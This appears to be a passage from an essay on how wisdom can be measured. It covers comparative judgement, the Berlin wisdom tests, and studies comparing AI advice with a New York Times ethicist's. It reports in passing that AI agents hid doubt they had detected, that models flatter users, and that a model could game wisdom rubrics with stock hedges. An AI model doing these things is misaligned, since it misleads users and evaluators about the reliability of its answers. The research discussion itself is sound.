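The scores of A, B and C are the logarithms of their strengths. They come to 1.39, 0.69 and 0, so B is exactly halfway between the other two. If the teachers agree on a mark of 40 for C and 70 for A, B gets 55. The first two lines would have been enough to work out the strengths, so the model can place A and C on one scale even if nobody has compared them. In the same way, thousands of scripts can share a scale when each has been compared with only a few others.

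*Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement* points out that comparison also removes differences in severity between graders. A strict teacher and a lenient one may give the same essay very different marks but still agree that it is better than another.

The resulting scores are fairly reliable. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how much of the spread in scores reflects real differences between the pieces. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019) covered 49 assessments and found that each piece needed 10 to 14 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (2025), drawing on 101 datasets, concludes that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough but recommends that researchers aim for 0.8 on the usual reliability statistic. According to *On the bias and stability of the results of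 comparative judgment*, that statistic can be too high, for instance when the judges apply different standards.

Comparing each of 100 essays ten times takes 500 decisions, because every decision counts for two essays. At half a minute per decision, teachers would need about four hours in total. They reach a stable ranking this way without a list of criteria, which is good evidence for the first step of the tacit-judgement argument, at least for school writing.

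No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools, first had language models give each piece of writing a mark. According to the company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, the models made "baffling errors" and often disagreed with the human consensus. They did much better when choosing between two pieces, just as general models could pick the better of two journal pitches more easily than they could place one in a tier. By February 2026, according to *Solving marking at scale!* (2026), the company had used a mixture of human and AI judgements on nearly half a million pieces of writing. In one version, people make 10% of the decisions, so that human judges see every script twice.

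No More Marking says on its website that its AI agrees with human decisions 82% to 83% of the time. Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool* reports 80% to 85% for the AI in English trials and 85% to 90% for teachers, with 77% for the AI in a history trial. The teachers made their largest errors when they were swayed by handwriting, which the AI avoids because it works from a typed transcript.

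These figures come from a company that sells the service and an article that recommends it. They also depend on which pieces the judges compared. Even excellent judges will split almost evenly over two essays of nearly equal quality, so the lower figure for history may mean only that the history essays were closer in quality. Earlier studies that Lin cites found that other AI judges tended to prefer longer answers, or whichever answer they read first. If teachers share a preference with the AI, measuring how often they agree won't reveal it. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that a machine needs a written rubric to recognise good work.

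Comparing answers doesn't remove the problem of unstated trade-offs, however. Suppose half the judges of the two travel answers want options and the other half want brevity. Each answer wins half the time, so the model gives both the same score, although none of the judges thinks they are equally good. Teachers who have marked the same kind of work for years may weigh its qualities in similar ways, but in a mixed group the score would depend on who was judging.

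The method also ranks pieces only against one another, so the best of a hundred foolish plans would rank first. Teachers can deal with this by including a few essays whose grades they already know, but evaluators have no equivalent for a kind of plan that nobody has tried.

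## Psychological tests that score wisdom

Since the 1980s, psychologists have tried to score wisdom itself against a fixed standard instead of by comparison. Their tests are the most direct attempt to find the observable signals that the measurability argument requires.

The best-known test comes from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. In *Wisdom*, Baltes and Staudinger (2000) define wisdom as expertise in the conduct and meaning of life. They also list properties that writers through history have attributed to it. One, which a defender of tacit judgement would accept, is that people recognise wisdom easily but find it difficult to specify. The Berlin researchers still tried to specify it, but accepted that no single method could capture everything the word means.

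### The Berlin Wisdom Paradigm

Staudinger, Smith and Baltes (1994), in *Manual for the Assessment of Wisdom-Related Knowledge*, give the procedure in detail:

1. An interviewer teaches the participant to think aloud, which means saying everything that comes to mind. The participant multiplies 24 by 36, names 20 animals and describes every turn on the way to the laboratory. After ten seconds of silence, the interviewer says "please continue speaking".
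2. The participant reads out a difficult problem in the life of an invented person and thinks aloud about what that person should do and consider. Participants may ask for more information, but the interviewer doesn't supply any.
3. The researchers type out the recording word for word.
4. Two or more raters mark the answer from 1 to 7 on one of five criteria. They don't know who gave the answer or what the other four criteria are.
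5. The researchers call an answer wise only if it gets a high mark, such as above 5, on all five criteria.

If the five marks are f, p, c, v and u, the last step is

wise = yes, if the lowest of f, p, c, v and u is above 5

This is stricter than adding up points, as the AI judge for *Xpertbench* does, because a high mark on one criterion can't make up for a low mark on another.

In one problem, a friend calls to say that he has decided to kill himself. In another, a doctor has told someone that they have a year to live. The researchers use invented people because they want to know what participants understand about life in general, not how well participants run their own lives.

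The Berlin team usually found its raters, who need not be psychologists, by placing newspaper advertisements for people who often gave advice. Raters first practise using the scale by rating how suitable vehicles are for carrying heavy cargo. They then rate fairy tales, which teaches them to compare each text with an ideal and to ignore its length. Each pair of raters then receives one criterion at random, agrees on what an ideal answer to the problem would contain, and marks practice answers until its marks match the project team's. Training for all five criteria takes six or seven days.

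### Marking one answer

One of the manual's problems concerns Joyce, a 60-year-old widow who has just taken a degree in business management and opened her own business. She hears that her son has been left with two small children. She could close the business and live with him, or help him pay for childcare. Suppose a participant gives this invented answer:

"She shouldn't close the business yet. I'd ring the son first and ask what he needs, because his wife may have died, or they may have had a row that will be over in a month. She could pay for a nursery and go up at weekends until the summer, then they can look at it again. If she closes it now, at sixty, she probably won't start another. But some women would put the grandchildren before any business, and if she's like that, I wouldn't try to talk her out of it."

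The marks below are also invented, but the criteria are the manual's.

| Criterion | What the rater looks for | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Broad and detailed knowledge of human nature and the course of life | 3 | Very little about how small children cope with such a change, or what a new business demands |
| Procedural knowledge | Good ways of making decisions, planning and giving advice | 6 | Finds out the facts, tries a temporary arrangement and sets a time to review it |
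| Life-span contextualism | How the problem connects with age, family, work and the times, and how these connections change | 4 | Considers Joyce's age, but not the son's work or who will look after her later |
| Value relativism | Awareness that people have different priorities, though some principles may be universal | 6 | Accepts that Joyce may care more about her grandchildren than her business |
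| Uncertainty | Awareness of what nobody can know, and a way of acting in spite of it | 6 | Doesn't assume what happened, and proposes something Joyce can reverse |

The average is 5, but the answer isn't wise by the Berlin rule because it falls short on two criteria. It may still be better advice than Joyce would get from most of her friends. The speaker may know a lot about small children but have thought it more urgent to ring the son. Raters can mark only what a participant says, so someone who goes straight to the most important question may score lower than someone who mentions everything that could matter.

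Baltes and Staudinger print two sample answers to a question about a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. The low-scoring speaker calls this a crazy idea and says that one has to tell her it isn't possible. The high-scoring speaker agrees that marriage at 15 is usually a bad thing, but adds that the girl may be dying, have lost her parents or live in another culture, and that one should consider her feelings and how to talk to her. The second answer is clearly more thoughtful, but in the shortened version they print, the speaker never says what the girl should do.

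### Who scores well

High scores are rare. In *Wisdom-related knowledge*, Smith and Baltes (1990) gave life-planning problems to 60 people in three age groups, and raters scored only 5% of the answers high enough to count as wise. Clinical psychologists, who work largely on such problems, did better than other professionals of similar education but still averaged only 3.8 across two studies, just below the middle of the scale.

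Psychologists wrote the criteria, so the criteria may simply describe how psychologists talk. *People nominated as wise* (Baltes, Staudinger and colleagues, 1995) tested this with people who had a reputation for wisdom. A panel of non-psychologists considered 156 public figures and chose 21, none of them a psychologist. This group scored at least as high as the clinical psychologists overall, and higher than any other group on the problem of the suicidal friend. High scores evidently don't depend on professional training. But people known for their wisdom are probably also good at talking, and the same eloquence may impress both the panel and the raters.

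Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, later studied less famous people. They asked the public in the Austrian province of Carinthia to nominate anyone they knew who was particularly wise. On one Berlin problem, 47 nominees averaged 3.17 and 47 other people of similar age and sex averaged 2.62, a gap of about half a standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen nominee would outscore a randomly chosen member of the other group about 65 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups scored the same. Part of the gap came from the nominees' better education and larger vocabulary, and once the researchers allowed for these, it was no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. Reputation is also a rough guide to wisdom, since some people knew their nominee much better than others did.

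### Recognising wisdom or sharing a manual

In the same study, two students marked each criterion after the usual training. The correlation between their marks was 0.72 for procedural knowledge, 0.68 for factual knowledge, 0.61 for value relativism, 0.53 for uncertainty and 0.47 for life-span contextualism. The total of all ten marks was fairly consistent, with a reliability of 0.85.

Such figures can't show that the raters recognise wisdom, because training continues until their marks match the project team's. If another laboratory's manual gave 7 points to short and decisive answers, its raters would probably agree with one another just as well after a week of training, and the speaker who called the girl's idea crazy would be rated the wise one. Lin found that AI judges' agreement on examination questions came mostly from the official answer. Berlin raters have much the same kind of guide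 in the ideal answer they settle on during training, and the project team makes the final decision on the marks.

Some evidence suggests that the raters share an understanding of wisdom that doesn't come only from the manual. According to Baltes and Staudinger, the panel chose the 21 public figures independently of the Berlin definition of wisdom, yet those people scored well. The criteria therefore overlap at least partly with what non-psychologists call wise. The students in Austria also agreed with one another less than raters in earlier studies, although they used the same manual. Glück and colleagues suggest that middle-aged academics may make better raters. If so, those academics have some knowledge or skill that a week of training doesn't provide.

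The scores on the five criteria also correlate at 0.50 to 0.77, even though different raters mark each criterion without knowing about the others. Something in the answers must cause this. It could be wisdom, and Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes (1997) argue that existing tests of intelligence and personality don't completely cover what the scores measure. But it could also be how fluently or how long people talk. In the Berlin procedure, researchers count the words in each answer so that they can check for an effect of length.

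Most of this evidence comes from comparing one opinion with another. A panel member, a trained rater and a neighbour who nominates someone may all be impressed by the same manner of speaking. To find out, researchers would need to know how the advice turned out, but no outcome is recorded for Joyce.

### Other ways of scoring wisdom

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo in Canada who co-wrote *Imagining and building wise machines*, developed a test that depends less on knowledge of life. In *Reasoning about Social Conflicts Improves into Old Age* (2010), he and his colleagues had people read about conflicts between groups and between individuals and predict how these would unfold. Coders then checked the responses for signs of wise reasoning, which in this approach means recognising the limits of one's own knowledge, considering other people's perspectives, expecting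 circumstances to change and looking for a compromise.

The invented answer about Joyce would probably do well on all four. The speaker doesn't know why the son is alone, wants to hear his side, plans to reconsider in the summer, and finds a compromise between Joyce's two options. The same answer failed the Berlin test, mainly because it lacked detail.

An easier method is to ask people to rate themselves. Self-report scales ask how far they agree with statements such as "I always try to look at all sides of a problem." These scales can mislead because a foolish person may agree strongly, while a wise person may agree less because they remember the times they didn't. Glück and colleagues gave three of these scales to their participants. The table compares them with the Berlin test.

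| Test, with its range of scores | Correlation with the Berlin test | Nominees' average | Other participants' average | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin test (1 to 7) | – | 3.17 | 2.62 | 0.5 |
| Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale (1 to 6) | 0.23 | 4.62 | 4.27 | 0.7 |
| Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale (1 to 5) | 0.25 | 3.82 | 3.60 | 0.6 |
| Adult Self-Transcendence Inventory (1 to 4) | 0.30 | 3.35 | 3.07 | 0.9 |

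A correlation of 0.25 means that one test accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Random error in the scores can lower a correlation, but psychologists have a standard correction for this:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

For the Berlin test and the Self-Assessed Wisdom Scale, this gives 0.23 / √(0.85 × 0.90), or 0.26. So random error explains very little of the disagreement. However, each participant answered only one Berlin problem, and a second might have revealed more random error. The self-report scales didn't agree closely with one another either, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.58.

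The questionnaires separated the nominees from other people slightly better than the Berlin test did, at a small fraction of the cost. This doesn't make them better tests of wisdom, because self-assured people may rate themselves highly and also impress the people who nominate them.

The choice of test can also change the answer to a basic question, such as whether people grow wiser with age. Baltes and Staudinger combined four studies with 533 participants and found no change in Berlin scores between about 25 and 75. Grossmann and his colleagues found that older people reasoned more wisely about conflicts than younger ones. In Austria, older people scored slightly lower on the Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale. Glück (2020), in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists’ Labs and Real Life*, points out that rejecting a test because its results contradict expectations about age is partly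 circular, since those expectations come from people's general ideas about wisdom and from psychologists' own theories.

### What the scores predict

A test of wisdom would be more convincing if high scorers went on to make better decisions. In 2000, Baltes and Staudinger had almost no evidence on whether people who did well on their test problems managed their own lives better, or whether others went to them for advice.

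More evidence supports Grossmann's test. In *A Route to Well-Being* (2013), he and his colleagues reported that in a random sample of Americans, those who reasoned more wisely were more satisfied with their lives, had better relationships and lived longer. Intelligence had no such association. Johnson and colleagues also cite research that links wise reasoning to cooperation. These results are encouraging, but they are correlations, and people may find it easier to be fair-minded about a quarrel when they are healthy and content. A long and happy life is also only loosely related to avoiding large-scale errors, which is Cotton-Barratt's idea of wisdom.

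Asking about invented people also may not show how wisely someone handles their own problems. In *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (2014), Grossmann and Ethan Kross found in experiments with 693 people that participants reasoned more wisely about someone else's problems than about their own. The difference disappeared when they looked at their own problems as an outsider would. Someone may therefore give excellent advice about Joyce and handle a crisis in their own family badly. This matters less for a machine that only gives advice than for an agent that has to act on its own plans.

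Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, conclude that psychologists don't yet have a comprehensive test that predicts wise behaviour in real life. Wisdom varies with the situation, and it shows in rare, difficult and emotional moments that researchers can't recreate in a laboratory. Grossmann (2023) adds that clear evidence about how experience, situation and culture affect wisdom began to appear only in the last decade or so.

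### The common wisdom model

In 2019 a group of wisdom researchers met in Toronto to settle some of their disagreements, guided by a survey of people in the field. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World*, published the next year, presents their common wisdom model, which has two parts. The first, perspectival metacognition, means monitoring and steering one's own thinking, which includes knowing the limits of one's knowledge, taking several perspectives, balancing them, and adapting to the context. The second is moral aspiration, such as concern for the common good as well as for oneself.

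The model explains why the Berlin criteria and Grossmann's look so similar. But it started from what researchers already believed, so it is weak evidence that they were right. Glück and Weststrate think it also matters whether people can use these abilities under pressure. In their own model, someone who can't regulate their emotions, or doesn't care about the others involved, may be unable to use what they know when they need it.

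The moral part of wisdom is difficult to score. According to *Gender Effect on Views of Wisdom and Wisdom Levels*, existing performance tests tend to treat wisdom as superior cognitive ability and neglect morality. A skilled confidence trickster, for example, knows human nature well, notices what each victim values and has a backup plan. He might score highly on all five criteria if asked about Joyce. Baltes and Staudinger considered adding a criterion for whether a speaker uses wisdom for the good of others as well as their own. That would help only if raters could distinguish real concern for others from a convincing imitation.

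### Building and testing a wise machine

Johnson and colleagues, including Grossmann, apply this research to AI. They think wisdom is for "intractable" problems, which analysis can't solve, for example because the values at stake have no common scale or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. People handle such problems with rules of thumb, stories and formal methods, but these often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" contradicts "he who hesitates is lost", though each is good advice on some occasions.

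On their account, people use metacognition to find the information a strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check whether the result makes sense. They illustrate this with Daphne, a leading cardiologist. She realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms and asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history. She considers whether his knowledge applies to this unusual case, then accepts his view. Her medical knowledge matters, but she is wise because of how she manages it.

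They argue that current AI systems are weakest at this kind of management, and that ordinary training may not fix it. Developers usually reward a model for its output, and an output may please a human judge for the wrong reasons. A model trained this way might copy a wise person's decisions without being able to tell when they apply. Johnson and colleagues suggest two changes:

- Developers could first train a model to recognise when a strategy is appropriate, such as when to be humble, and then train it to carry the strategy out.
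- They could have the model state both its strategy and its answer, and reward it only if both are right.

They also suggest changing how the systems work. A model could pause and look for outside help when its confidence drops below a set level, or a separate module could check its reasoning for contradictions.

They see several difficulties in testing the result. Wise decisions depend on context, so each problem has to be nearly as detailed as a real situation. Evaluators have to judge the reasoning as well as the outcome, but the reasons a language model gives are often not the ones that produced its answer. Researchers can already test whether a model's confidence is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. These tests are rigorous, but their tasks are narrow and much simpler than a family argument.

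Johnson and colleagues would start with the tests psychologists use on people. They would write new and more detailed dilemmas, including some an AI agent might face itself, such as whether to carry out an ethically doubtful request. Human raters would score the answers, or other models would if their scores converged. They accept that this is only a first step and that developers should introduce such systems slowly, because nobody can fully evaluate wisdom in advance.

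The published problems and the scoring criteria are probably both in a model's training data. New dilemmas would prevent the model from repeating answers it has seen, but they wouldn't hide the criteria. Participants in Berlin studies don't know what the raters are looking for, or even that the test is about wisdom. According to Glück and colleagues, an earlier experiment found that telling people to give a wise answer made some of them do worse. A language model that has read the manual could mention age, culture, differing values and the unpredictable future in every answer. The manual gives raters some protection, because it requires a speaker to manage uncertainty and not merely acknowledge it. But Glück and colleagues' own example of a good remark about uncertainty includes the words "I really don't know how any of this would work out", which a model could add to any answer.

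Agreement between AI judges would not solve this. Rao and Callison-Burch found that AI judges from different companies tended to make the same mistakes, so they might all overrate the same phrases.

### Accurate but not humble

Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested one part of wisdom, humility, in AI agents that search for information to answer factual questions. For each model, they chose questions that it answered confidently but wrongly. They then gave these questions to an agent built on that model, which was likely to find evidence against its belief as it searched. An AI judge, GPT-5, read what the agent had written and decided whether it had noticed a conflict along the way and whether its final answer admitted any remaining doubt.

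Across all the combinations of agent and question set, more accurate agents tended to show less humility, admitting doubt less often when they were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, correctly answered 55% of the questions in a set of difficult web searches. It was also very good at noticing conflicts, scoring 90% on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. Yet it admitted no doubt in any of its roughly 50 wrong answers. An agent running GPT-5 correctly answered 51% of the questions in another set and admitted no doubt in any of its roughly 24 wrong answers.

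The trend is less certain than the individual cases because each agent combined a particular model with particular software, the question sets differed in difficulty, and some of the most accurate agents gave very few wrong answers. The models are also no longer the strongest available. But Claude Code's results show that an agent can notice a problem and still leave it out of its answer, so testing accuracy can't replace testing humility.

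The researchers then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. This made the GPT-5 agent sound humbler but didn't improve its answers. On one set of questions, the share of wrong answers in which it admitted doubt rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%.

It is hard to tell whether the agent had become humble or merely hesitant, because of how Sun and colleagues measured admissions of doubt:

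rate = wrong answers that admit doubt / all wrong answers

The formula leaves out the right answers, so an agent that ended every answer with "I may be mistaken" would score 100%. Suppose two agents each answer 100 questions and get 40 wrong. One admits doubt in 30 of its wrong answers and 6 of its right ones, for a score of 75%. The other admits doubt every time and scores 100%, even though its warnings don't help a user tell the wrong answers from the right ones. The first agent's warnings are useful because 30 of the 36 answers where it admits doubt, or 83%, are wrong.

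Sun and colleagues also compared the AI judge with people, who labelled 50 final answers and 50 passages from the agents' work.

| What they had to decide | How often two people agreed | How often the AI judge matched the majority of people |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent notice the conflict? | 76.0% | 70.0% |
| Did the final answer admit doubt? | 85.3% | 72.0% |

AI judges from three companies agreed on whether final answers admitted doubt about 88% to 93% of the time across the full data. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because few of the answers admitted doubt, and judges who nearly always say "no" will often agree. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.44 to 0.52, where 1 is perfect. Recognising that someone has admitted doubt about a fact is also much simpler than marking a long answer about Joyce.

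A Berlin rater faces the same difficulty as a user of these two agents. A single answer can show that a speaker expressed uncertainty, but not whether the speaker is uncertain at the right times. To find out, the rater would need the same person's answers to many problems and would need to know which were wrong. Unlike Sun and colleagues' questions, the problems in a wisdom test have no correct answers to check against.

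## Advice that readers judge to be wise

People who read a newspaper advice column form opinions on whether the advice is wise, even though they lack a Berlin rater's manual and week of training and seldom learn what became of the person who wrote in. Researchers have used such opinions to compare AI advice with that of a respected human adviser.

### The columnist and the chatbots

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral dilemmas in "The Ethicist", a column in the New York Times. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared his advice on 50 dilemmas with advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful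 and correct than Appiah's. Their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. A researcher quoted in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* called the advantage slight.

The raters didn't know beforehand that an AI had written some of the advice, but they could often tell which advice was the AI's. Their opinion of AI may therefore have influenced their ratings.

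As its title indicates, the study measured perceived expertise. GPT-4o's advice seemed better to 900 people, who would not face the consequences of following it. Nobody checked what happened to the people who had written to Appiah.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, made a similar comparison with more experienced judges. They used GPT-4 and 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release, so the model couldn't have read Appiah's answers. They also gave it one of his replies to imitate so that the styles would differ less. The judges were 17 academics and clergy with experience of ethics, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online. None knew who had written which answer.

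Some of the judges rated single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7. The AI's answers averaged 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. The other judges saw both answers and chose the AI's as more useful 57% of the time. The academics and clergy chose it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to distinguish this from an even split.

Meincke and colleagues then divided 642 people into three groups.

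| What participants saw | How often they preferred the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both answers, without their sources | 53.7% |

The last two groups read the same answers, so the label alone made a seven-point difference. The first row isn't strictly comparable, because that group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. On four dilemmas, people preferred the AI less often after reading its answer. On these, Appiah had said clearly what to do, and the AI had been more abstract.

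### What makes a person seem wise

The tacit-judgement argument holds that people recognise wisdom by taking in many cues at once. If so, it should be hard to predict whom they will call wise. Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents*, with about 2,700 people in 16 samples, including students in Peru and Meitei people in India.

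Each participant received short descriptions of ten people, including themselves, a scientist, a teacher, a politician and a 75-year-old. They compared one of the ten with each of the other nine on 19 characteristics, making up to 171 comparisons. For example, they judged whether the teacher was more likely than the scientist to think logically, or to care about other people's feelings, when facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. Participants also rated how wise each person was.

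The researchers then found two groups of characteristics that rose and fell together. "Reflective orientation" covers thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling one's emotions and applying past experience. "Socio-emotional awareness" covers care for others' feelings, attention to their views and readiness to admit one may be wrong. The same two groups appeared in all eight cultural regions, with small differences.

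If R is how reflective someone seems and S is how socially and emotionally aware, with 0 as the average for each, the model for the wisdom rating is

wisdom = 0.51R − 0.15S + 0.09RS

Because of the last term, one more unit of S changes the rating by −0.15 + 0.09R, which is positive only if R is greater than about 1.7. So caring about others makes a very reflective person seem slightly wiser and everyone else seem less wise. Participants rated the scientist wiser than the teacher, even though they thought the two were about equally reflective and the teacher was more caring.

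These two dimensions are far from a complete account of the ratings. Reflective orientation correlated with rated wisdom at 0.47 and socio-emotional awareness at 0.23, while the two correlated with each other at 0.69. Leaving out the RS term, the share of the variation in wisdom ratings that they explain together is

(0.47² + 0.23² − 2 × 0.47 × 0.23 × 0.69) / (1 − 0.69²) = 0.24

A formula with two factors that anyone can state therefore reproduces about a quarter of what looks like intuition. The other three quarters could include subtler perception that nobody can put into words, or could be mostly noise. Goldberg could check his psychologists' judgements against diagnoses, but there is no such check on how wise an invented scientist is.

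The study is also a limited test of the tacit-judgement argument. Participants read a sentence about a person's job or age and never saw anyone make a decision, so they were reporting whom they would expect to be wise. They rated people of higher status as more reflective, and women as very slightly less reflective than men. The researchers also took the 19 characteristics from existing theories of wisdom, so the results could not include a cue that no theorist had written down.

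### Voting on which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked people about values instead of persons. They wanted to know which values should guide a chatbot's advice, and they tried their method on 500 people who were representative of Americans in age, sex and politics:

1. The participant picks one of three questions to a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion. In another, a parent asks how to handle a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.
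2. GPT-4 interviews the participant about what a good reply should take into account. If the participant answers with a slogan, it asks about a real choice in the participant's life and what they paid attention to at the time.
3. GPT-4 turns the answers into a "values card", which has a title and a short list of things to attend to. The system merges cards that mean the same thing.
4. GPT-4 writes stories about people who used to choose by one value and now choose by another. The participant reads three of these and says whether the person became wiser.
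5. If most participants say yes, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The values and arrows together form a "moral graph".

Like Crandall's interviews with nurses, this one works by keeping people to a particular case.

Three of the parenting cards show how the graph works: instilling discipline, igniting curiosity and fostering a healthy family environment. Participants agreed that curiosity was wiser than discipline where the problem was motivation. In the story, someone realises that discipline was only meant to give a sense of achievement, and that curiosity can do this better. The graph had no arrow between curiosity and the family environment because participants thought both mattered in their own way.

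To rank the values, Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages. In simplified form, the score s of a value v is

s(v) = 1 + 0.85 × [sum of s(u) / k(u)]

The sum covers every value u with an arrow to v, k(u) is the number of arrows leaving u, and 0.85 is the usual setting. With only these three cards, discipline scores 1, curiosity scores 1 + 0.85 × 1 = 1.85, and the family environment scores 1.

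Now suppose most participants had also judged the family environment wiser than curiosity. The family environment's score would rise to 1 + 0.85 × 1.85 = 2.57. The two values would tie if we only counted arrows, since each would have one pointing to it, but in PageRank an arrow counts for more when it comes from a highly ranked value.

The full graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small loop in which the verdicts contradicted one another. When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its position was fair. On the abortion question, women with experience of the decision most often expressed the value "informed autonomy". It rose towards the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. If this holds for other subjects, the method could find experienced people's views without anyone deciding beforehand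 who the experts are.

Participants produced a consistent ranking without having to define wisdom, which is some evidence for the first step of the tacit-judgement argument. But Klingefjord and colleagues defined one value as wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, because it clarifies what mattered or balances it with other concerns. They had GPT-4 write stories in which the change from one value to another looked like a gain of this kind, so participants were judging persuasive stories that already favoured one side. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the model's biases could influence the result. One check would be to have GPT-4 write the opposite story, about someone who gives up curiosity for discipline, and see how many people call that person wiser too.

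The cards can also leave out conditions that participants place on their values. One participant told the interviewer that an abortion would be murder, and GPT-4 produced a card about helping users to follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage anyone to follow a false religion, and accepted the card "only with fellow Christians". The printed card omits that condition. Most participants were satisfied with the process, but this doesn't show that the top-ranked values lead to good advice. Klingefjord and colleagues had not yet trained a chatbot on the graph.

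### Readers and AI judges on the same stories

Developers would like AI judges to stand in for such readers. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested whether they can do this for fiction, where quality also depends on readers' impressions. AI models wrote 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a "reasoning" model, trained to work through a problem before answering, and the other from a model without this training. Seven students of English and psychology read every pair without knowing which model wrote each story. They judged five aspects of psychological depth, including authenticity and empathy, and said which story they preferred overall.

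The AI judge combined several models that had agreed fairly well with people on an earlier set of stories, with a correlation of 0.646.

| Pairing | Readers' votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the AI judge chose it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic effort) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 20 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 19 of 20 |
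| All pairs | 55.2% | 59 of 60 |

For the GPT stories, the judge and the readers differ partly in consistency. A judge with a mild but steady preference will choose the same side nearly every time, while seven people with the same average preference will split their votes. The disagreement is clearer for the DeepSeek stories, where readers leaned towards the model that the judge almost always rejected, although the readers' preference was weak enough to be due to chance.

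The judge tended to give higher marks for engagement to stories with shorter sentences (a correlation of −0.70), so it may have been responding to style more than depth. The readers may have done the same, since they were more likely to prefer the reasoning model's story when its sentences were shorter than the competing story's.

The readers hardly agreed. Pairs of readers made the same choice 53.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. In the earlier set, where the stories differed much more in quality, agreement corrected for chance had been about 0.72. One reader chose the reasoning model 80% of the time and another 37%, and their comments suggest they cared about different things, such as clear storytelling or emotional force. With seven readers, it is hard to separate real differences in taste from noise. Still, if people don't agree on which of two similar stories is better, an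 AI judge has no single human verdict to match, and two sensible advisers may be just as hard to rank.

### Tone, agreement and confidence

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, objects to using crowds to judge moral advice. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he says that someone who reads a dilemma quickly may reject an answer that Appiah has considered long and earnestly. Such readers may reward a pleasant tone, confidence, or agreement with their own opinions.

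The evidence is strongest for tone. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which The Decoder says may explain part of its advantage. In an earlier study by Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 299 Americans rated GPT-4's moral judgements higher than students'. The title of a published reply attributes this result to style: *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025). Style probably isn't the whole explanation, since GPT-4 still did as well as Appiah when imitating him. But Meincke and colleagues accept that their participants judged the advice and its delivery together. Terwiesch told Scientific American that someone skilled at persuasion can also persuade you that their ethical advice is good.

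An AI's agreement is a greater danger for people who ask about their own lives. Appiah's raters were reading about strangers, so flattery of the letter-writer wouldn't have pleased them in the same way. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI models flattered and sided with the user more than human advisers did, and in which such advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict. But in another experiment the paper cites, few people adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

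Advice can also sound good but be unreliable in a way that a reader can't detect from one answer. Maier, the researcher who spoke to PsyPost, had found that AI models have a "yes–no bias", which people don't share. A model with this bias tends towards the same word however one phrases the question. If it answers "no" to both "Should I tell her?" and "Should I keep it from her?", it has given opposite advice on the same problem. Each answer might come with excellent reasons. An evaluator could catch this by asking both questions, without knowing which answer was right.

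The reply to Marcus is that experts judge by impressions too. Appiah's long and earnest thought is a reason to take his answer seriously, but it isn't a record of good results. Experts also don't agree on a standard. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's verdicts on cases. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so it could only approximate the judgement of the one who had trained it.

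This reply is fair, but it doesn't strengthen the crowd's verdict. If laypeople and experts can both mistake good delivery for good judgement, their ratings can't show whether Appiah or GPT-4o gives better advice. The reader still has to take the advice on faith, as Delaney feared.

### Following people after the advice

Researchers could randomly assign people who face a real decision to advice from an AI, advice from a person or no advice, and compare the groups a year later. At the start, readers who don't know the source could rate how wise each piece of advice seems. Researchers could then check whether people who received the highest-rated advice did better.

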